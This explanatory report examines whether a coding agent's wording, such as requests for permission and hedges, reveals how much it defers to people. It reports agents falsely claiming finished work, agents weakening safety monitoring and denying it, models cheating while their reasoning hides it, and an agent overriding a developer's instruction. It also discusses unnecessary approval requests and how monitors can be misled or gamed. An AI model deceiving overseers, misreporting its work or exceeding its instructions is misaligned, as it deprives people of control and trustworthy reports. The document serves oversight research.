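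An agent's wording can also stop matching its behaviour when training doesn't penalise particular words. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Some of the training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from writing very differently than it did before. With this penalty, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The penalty may have preserved the old style of reasoning while the reward for cheating changed the solutions.

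For similar reasons, Anthropic is cautious about reasoning transcripts when it investigates misbehaviour. These experiments were about cheating, and training might affect asking permission differently. But if a company penalised an agent during training for writing "I'll do this without asking", the agent could stop writing the sentence and still not ask. An engineer who saw fewer such sentences after an update would need to know whether the company had trained on the reasoning.

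### "I ran the migration"

An agent's reports of finished work should be its most accurate self-reports, because it can usually check them against tool results. Some are accurate even about the agent's own mistakes. The agent that erased PocketOS's database admitted that it had acted without being asked, and GLM-5.3-Flash correctly identified the mistake that made its edit fail.

Other reports are false. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 in which 20 researchers tried to make a group of agents fail. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had their own email accounts, file storage and command-line access. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. For example, agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

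In the researchers' first case, Natalie Shapira asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email account as a "nuclear" option. Shapira approved, and approved again when Ash checked with her. Ash then reported "Email account RESET completed". In fact, it had disabled its local email program and lost access to its mail, without properly confirming that the secret was gone. The account was with an outside provider, so a copy could have survived there.

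Ash asked Shapira for permission before a drastic step and then asked again, but Shapira had no authority over the agent, which belonged to another researcher, Chris Wendler. Counting requests for permission would make Ash's log look very deferential, even though Ash had not consulted the person entitled to decide.

These agents also asked for detailed instructions more often than Shapira and colleagues expected, even when told to act on their own. The same group of agents can therefore ask frequent questions and make false reports. The researchers were looking for failures and did not try to measure how common they were, so the cases can't show how far to trust an ordinary summary.

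When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked coding agents' claims, their human reader found support for only about a third of them. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, because the log may leave out the evidence. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring and that one had then falsely denied it.

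An agent's false report can be a mistake or an attempt to mislead. An agent may write "I ran the migration" because it sent the command and never read the error that came back. The engineer would be misinformed either way, and might approve the next step believing from the report that the first had worked.

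## Testing wording against what agents do

An agent can report a migration that never ran, so an engineer can't judge its wording against its own account. The engineer needs an independent record of what the agent did and which decisions belonged to people. They can then check whether an agent that writes fewer requests or hedges also leaves fewer decisions to people.

### Five measures of deference

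| Behaviour | What to count |
|---|---|
| Asking before consequential steps | Of the steps that needed approval, the share that the agent asked about first |
| Waiting for the answer | Of its requests, the share where it held off until a person replied |
| Obeying a refusal | Of the refusals, the share after which it never took the refused step by any route |
| Staying within scope | Of the changes it made, the share that the user's instructions covered |
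| Accepting interruption | Of the interruptions, the share after which it stopped and did not resume without a new instruction |

To measure how often an agent asks for approval when it should, an engineer has to know which steps needed approval. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave every simulated task a ledger that marks actions as allowed, forbidden or requiring a named person's confirmation. Without such a ledger, an agent that asks less because its work has become safer looks the same as one that has stopped asking about dangerous steps.

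The figures also have to come from agents carrying out tasks, because the models Pochampally tested asked less often when acting in scenarios than when judging them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements on 48 scenarios, but ended only 4.2% of its attempts at the same scenarios with a question to the user.

Whether an agent waits can depend on how it sends its message. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot with one tool that asks the user something and waits, and another that tells the user something and carries on. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, similarly pauses the agent immediately for a permission request but not for a notification. With tools like these, the engineer can measure waiting without interpreting any words. An agent that sends "May I run the migration?" as a notification carries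 on without an answer, while one that sends "I'll run the migration next" through the tool that waits gives the engineer a chance to object.

Some agents ask for permission again after the user has given it. In one of Pochampally's tests, a simulated user approved messages that the agent had asked to send. Claude then sent the message in 10 of 15 attempts, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS did so in 6 of 15. In the remaining attempts, the agents asked a second time. Anyone counting requests would conclude that these agents had left two decisions to the user when there was only one.

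In 268 of Pochampally's test runs, the simulated user refused an action, and no model went on to take it. The test checked the final state of the files and calendars, so a polite reply could not hide a violation. But these were short tasks with a written policy, and the wording of a refusal may matter in longer ones. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds, and suggests naming who refused and stating that the action did not happen. An engineer who compares logs from two periods should therefore check that the harness phrased refusals the same way in both.

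Whether an agent stays within scope is easiest to measure when its output shows whether it obeyed. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row under a standing instruction, and a program searched the resulting code for signs that the agent had obeyed. In one experiment, the instruction was to save time by skipping a repeated security check, while comments in the code argued for keeping it. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in all ten runs. The check may have been a good idea, but the developers had decided against it. A search like this can't distinguish defiance from error, and in some runs without such comments, a judge model did not classify the violations as deliberate.

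Accepting interruption is the hardest of the five to observe, because the harness may stop the agent by force. The engineer would learn more from what the agent does afterwards, such as whether it resumes the interrupted migration as soon as it receives another message. The available figures count how often people interrupt, so they provide little information about how agents respond.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

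Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) contains the largest set of such figures. Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code and classify why the agent had stopped. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
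| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

Only the 11% are requests for approval. The 35% also leave a decision to the user, but about how to proceed, not whether to. A search for "may I" would miss a question like "I could rebuild the index or drop it. Which would you prefer?" The 21% and the 12% are mostly requests for things the agent lacks, so they show little about who decides.

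Claude Code asked clarifying questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat aware of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so the rise in automatic approval doesn't by itself show that they had given up control. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. They may also have been attempting harder tasks, which would need more correction.

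A later report, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to counting decisions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. An engineer could apply the same method before and after an update and compare the shares with the agent's wording. However, the shares could partly reflect that wording, because the model relies on the transcript and might attribute a decision to the user whenever the agent wrote "as you prefer".

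### Settings, users and tasks

Counts of behaviour, like counts of words, can change for reasons unrelated to the model. Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since 14 August new sessions on several plans have started by default in a mode where an automatic check reviews actions instead. Many logs from the second half of August should therefore contain far fewer approval requests than those from July, even where the same model did the same work.

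Individual users can cause a similar drop by clicking "always allow". *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* notes that this permission may cover one exact command, all commands that begin the same way, or everything a tool can do. Broader permissions lead to fewer requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off, so agents in those sessions had no approval prompts to wait for.

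People also differ in how much they delegate. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers to rate how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 activities, such as planning and testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The ratings were self-reported, and most of the variation remained unexplained. Still, if the shop hired a second engineer who delegated more freely, its agent could start asking less often without any update. Expertise may also have an effect. In Anthropic's data, the agent took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about twelve per prompt from an expert.

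Whether agents appear to defer more on harder tasks depends on the measure. Claude Code asked more questions on harder tasks, but on Anthropic's public API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and only 67% for the most complex. An engineer who had only one of these measures could conclude that complex work leaves more to people, or that it leaves less, depending on the measure. The two samples cover different products, and Claude estimated the human involvement and often reported it where there was none.

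People may also approve an agent's actions with little thought. Claude Code users accepted 97% of permission prompts, but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. In a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, though they may have been less careful than usual because the test environment put nothing of their own at risk. An agent that waits for such an approval is still deferring, because it leaves the decision to the person, but approvals in a log don't show that the person was paying attention.

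### Changing permissions and style separately

An engineer can test whether a wording measure tracks who decides by varying an agent's permissions and style independently. In every run, the agent works on the same tasks with a copy of the database. In half of the runs, the engineer's instructions require approval before the agent changes the database. In the other half, they give that approval in advance. Within each half, the agent writes gently in some runs and bluntly in others. A valid measure should change with the permissions and stay the same when only the style changes.

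The numbers below are invented.

| Permissions | Style | Requests for approval per session | Hedges per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer keeps the decision | Gentle | 1.2 | 14 |
| Engineer keeps the decision | Blunt | 1.1 | 5 |
| Engineer has approved in advance | Gentle | 0.3 | 13 |
| Engineer has approved in advance | Blunt | 0.2 | 4 |

Approval in advance lowers the number of requests by 0.9 per session, averaged over the two styles, while bluntness lowers it by only 0.1, averaged over the two permission settings. Permissions change the number of hedges by 1, and style changes it by 9. The engineer in this example could therefore use the request count and should discard the hedge count. Before starting, they should also decide how large a style effect they will tolerate, because a small experiment can miss one that would matter in practice.

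If one version of the permission instructions contains "ask" and "approval" and the other does not, the agent may just repeat the engineer's vocabulary, so it helps to write each version in several ways. *SudoBench*, a set of 135 paired scenarios, avoids this problem by keeping the prompt identical and changing only the surrounding authorization, so that the agent should comply in one case and refuse in the other. The tools must also let unauthorized actions through to the copied database, because every agent would appear to wait if the harness blocked them.

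A style instruction can change behaviour as well as tone. Isley and colleagues found that telling models to be more receptive also made them side with users more often. The engineer therefore has to check that the agent asks, waits and obeys equally in both styles. Alternatively, the engineer can let the agent finish and then have a different model reword the log. This keeps the actions the same, but the reworded text may differ from what the agent would have written in that style.

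Rewording a log while the agent is still working is riskier, because agents read their own notes. When a long job fills an agent's context, the agent may write a summary, lose most of the earlier text and continue from the summary. Chu restored the simulated task to that moment, replaced certain sentences in the summary with neutral filler, and ran the agent again. When Chu removed false statements that an action had been approved, the number of runs with unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 of 120, though Chu chose this analysis after seeing the data. In the main planned test, removing invented restrictions had no clear effect. The agent asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs before the change and 119 of 148 after it. These edits removed claims about permission, and changing "I'll" to "may I" might have less effect.

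Another of Chu's experiments shows why the engineer should separate necessary requests from unnecessary ones. The system prompt for two small models contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Without changing the permissions, Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining that approval was needed only where the rules or the user's request called for it. The number of test runs with an unnecessary request fell from 278 to 112 of 1,920, while the number with a necessary request barely changed, from 1,030 to 1,015. Unauthorized actions did not change significantly. A reader who counted all requests together would have seen a fall and might have suspected that the agents were deferring less.

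Agreement with human labels is a weaker test of a measure than comparison with what agents do. Pochampally wrote a simple rule, after seeing the test scenarios, to show that a high agreement score can be misleading. The rule decided whether an agent should act or ask by searching for risk words and signs of missing information. It matched the majority of human annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But when Pochampally changed one important feature of a scenario, such as whether the user had requested the action, the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs. The models' decisions moved in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of pairs.

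Even a measure that passes the crossed experiment might not detect a fall in deference. The experiment shows whether wording reflects the permissions in force, but the engineer is worried about an agent that ignores them. Testing whether the measure detects such an agent requires agents that behave differently under the same permissions. Saebo and colleagues' method could supply them, since GPT-5 mini went from following its instruction to breaking it within a single series of requests. If the agent's wording stayed the same over those requests, the measure would not have detected the change.

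### Whether wording helps predict the next action

A wording measure might pass these tests and still add nothing to what the engineer can learn from the agent's actions. To check, the engineer could predict in two ways whether the agent will take its next consequential step without the approval it needs. The first prediction would use the tool calls so far, the permissions in force, and earlier approvals and refusals. The second would add the agent's wording. If both were equally accurate on new sessions, the engineer could ignore the wording.

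The wording forecast must use only text that the agent wrote before the step, because a later statement such as "I ran the migration" reports the step rather than predicting it. The engineer should also test both forecasts on a later version of the model, since a phrase that helped predict behavior in one version may be only a habit of style in the next.

Searches of preprints posted since mid-2025 turned up no study that compares counts of modal verbs or request forms in agent logs with logged approvals, waits or refusals. The closest work classifies messages between agents. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) sorts them into ten kinds, including directives ("Wait before querying!"), offers and commitments. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) uses simple word patterns to find instructions and questions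 in tens of thousands of messages from agents playing a game together. These methods could be useful for the missing comparison, but messages between agents are not requests to people. The sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected might be suitable, because they include real users who interrupt and correct their agents. A researcher would first have to check whether the logs also record approvals and refusals.

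The available evidence on whether wording predicts what agents do is indirect. In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, Sarfati found that a keyword list did only slightly better than guessing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that words such as "wait" and "but" remained common at the start of sentences in a model's reasoning even after the model had settled on its answer, so they did not reliably show that it was still reconsidering.

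Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code's automatic check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tools' results. Anthropic was concerned that an agent could lead the check to a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had already approved. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results, the check did worse on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. Because both were added together, the agent's wording may not have caused the drop, and 52 cases is a small sample. The result does show that giving such a check more text doesn't automatically make it more accurate.

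Tool calls alone are not enough either. *Same Action, Different Justification* compares pairs of runs that end in the same action, which was authorized in only one of them. Judges given only the tool, its target and its settings almost always failed on cases that depended on how far someone had delegated authority. A version of Anthropic's check that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The action-based forecast therefore needs the user's instructions and the history of approvals. Otherwise, the wording forecast would do better merely because the agent's text mentioned them.

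Wording may be more useful when the engineer compares each statement with the action it refers to. *Empty Commitments* (2026) checks an agent's promise to do something later by looking for a tool call in the same turn that would make it possible, such as scheduling a task. "I'll run the migration at midnight" would count as unsupported if the agent had scheduled nothing. The engineer could similarly check "I'll wait for your approval" by looking for any change to the database before the user replied.

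### Wording as a cheap first check

Suppose the shop's company has 2,000 sessions to review, and in 100 of them the agent left fewer decisions to people than it should have. A wording measure flags 60% of those 100 and 15% of the other 1,900. These numbers are invented, but a measure with these rates would be fairly informative.

| | Real fall in deference | No real fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
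| Flagged | 60 | 285 | 345 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 1,615 | 1,655 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Only 60 of the 345 flags (about 17%) are right, so restricting the agent's permissions after every flag would usually be a mistake. The measure is four times as likely to flag a session with a real fall as one without, but most flags still come from sessions without a fall because those sessions are much more common.

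The flags could still save a lot of reading. If a person needs ten minutes per session, reading all 2,000 would take about 333 hours. Reading only the 345 flagged sessions would take about 58 hours and could find 60 of the 100 real cases. A random 345 sessions would contain about 17. The other 40 cases would go unnoticed if the engineer read only flagged sessions, so the engineer should also read a random sample of unflagged ones to estimate how many the measure misses.

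Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code judges the agent's actions, not its wording. A quick filter gives a one-word verdict, and only the actions it flags get a second review with written reasoning. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and adding the review cut this to 0.4%. But the share of overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, because the review cleared some that the filter had caught. Suppose 20 of 10,000 actions were overeager. The filter would flag about 19 of them and about 850 harmless ones, so about 2% of its flags would be right. After the review, about 17 overeager and 40 harmless actions would still be flagged, so roughly 30% of the flags would be right.

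A wording filter is worth using only if checking every session more closely would be expensive. Suppose the company had software that compared every action with the permissions in force, caught 90% of real falls in deference, and wrongly flagged 2% of other sessions. Run on all 2,000 sessions, it would find 90 real cases and raise 38 false alarms. Run only on the 345 sessions that the wording measure had flagged, it would find 54 real cases and raise about 6 false alarms. If the software cost almost nothing to run, the main effect of filtering by wording first would be to miss 36 real cases that the software would otherwise have found. The filter is more useful when a person has to read the sessions, or when the logs don't record permissions and software therefore can't check actions against them.

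The filter would also need regular maintenance. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) proposes estimating a model's uncertainty with little computation, from the ratio of hedging words to checking words in its reasoning. It builds a separate word list for each model, because a fixed list can miss phrases that a particular model uses often. A list of ways to ask permission would probably need to be rebuilt after each model update.

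### If companies train models on the measure

A wording filter works only as long as the wording goes with the behaviour. If a company rewarded a model for writing "May I?", the model could earn the reward by asking before important steps, but also by asking about trivial ones or by asking and then carrying on without waiting. Google's accidental penalty on a model's reasoning had a comparable effect. The model mentioned its shortcuts less and took more of them.

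In the example of 2,000 sessions, if the agent learned to add polite requests in exactly those sessions where it was overstepping, the measure might flag only 15% of them, the same rate as for other sessions. Only 15 of the 300 flags would then be real cases, and the flagged sessions would be no more likely to contain a problem than sessions picked at random. The average number of requests per session would also have risen, so the agent would look more deferential in the company's own figures.

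Chu relays an account from OpenAI that, during training, some models wrote summaries with instructions for the next stage of the job to hide failures or invent missing data. A monitor flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and OpenAI says better grading lowered the rate in later runs. The models may have stopped writing such instructions or started phrasing them in ways the monitor missed. To find out which, someone would have to check whether the later stages of those jobs still hid failures.

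Selecting a model can have the same effect as training it. If a company produced ten versions of a model and released the one whose logs contained the most requests for permission, it would favour versions that ask often, whether or not they wait for the answer. To use wording as a warning sign, a company would have to keep it out of both training and selection, and repeat the crossed experiment with each new version.

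It is safer to reward waiting for answers and obeying refusals, because software can check both against the state of the database. A model could still exploit such a reward by asking about everything, so the company would also have to penalise unnecessary requests.
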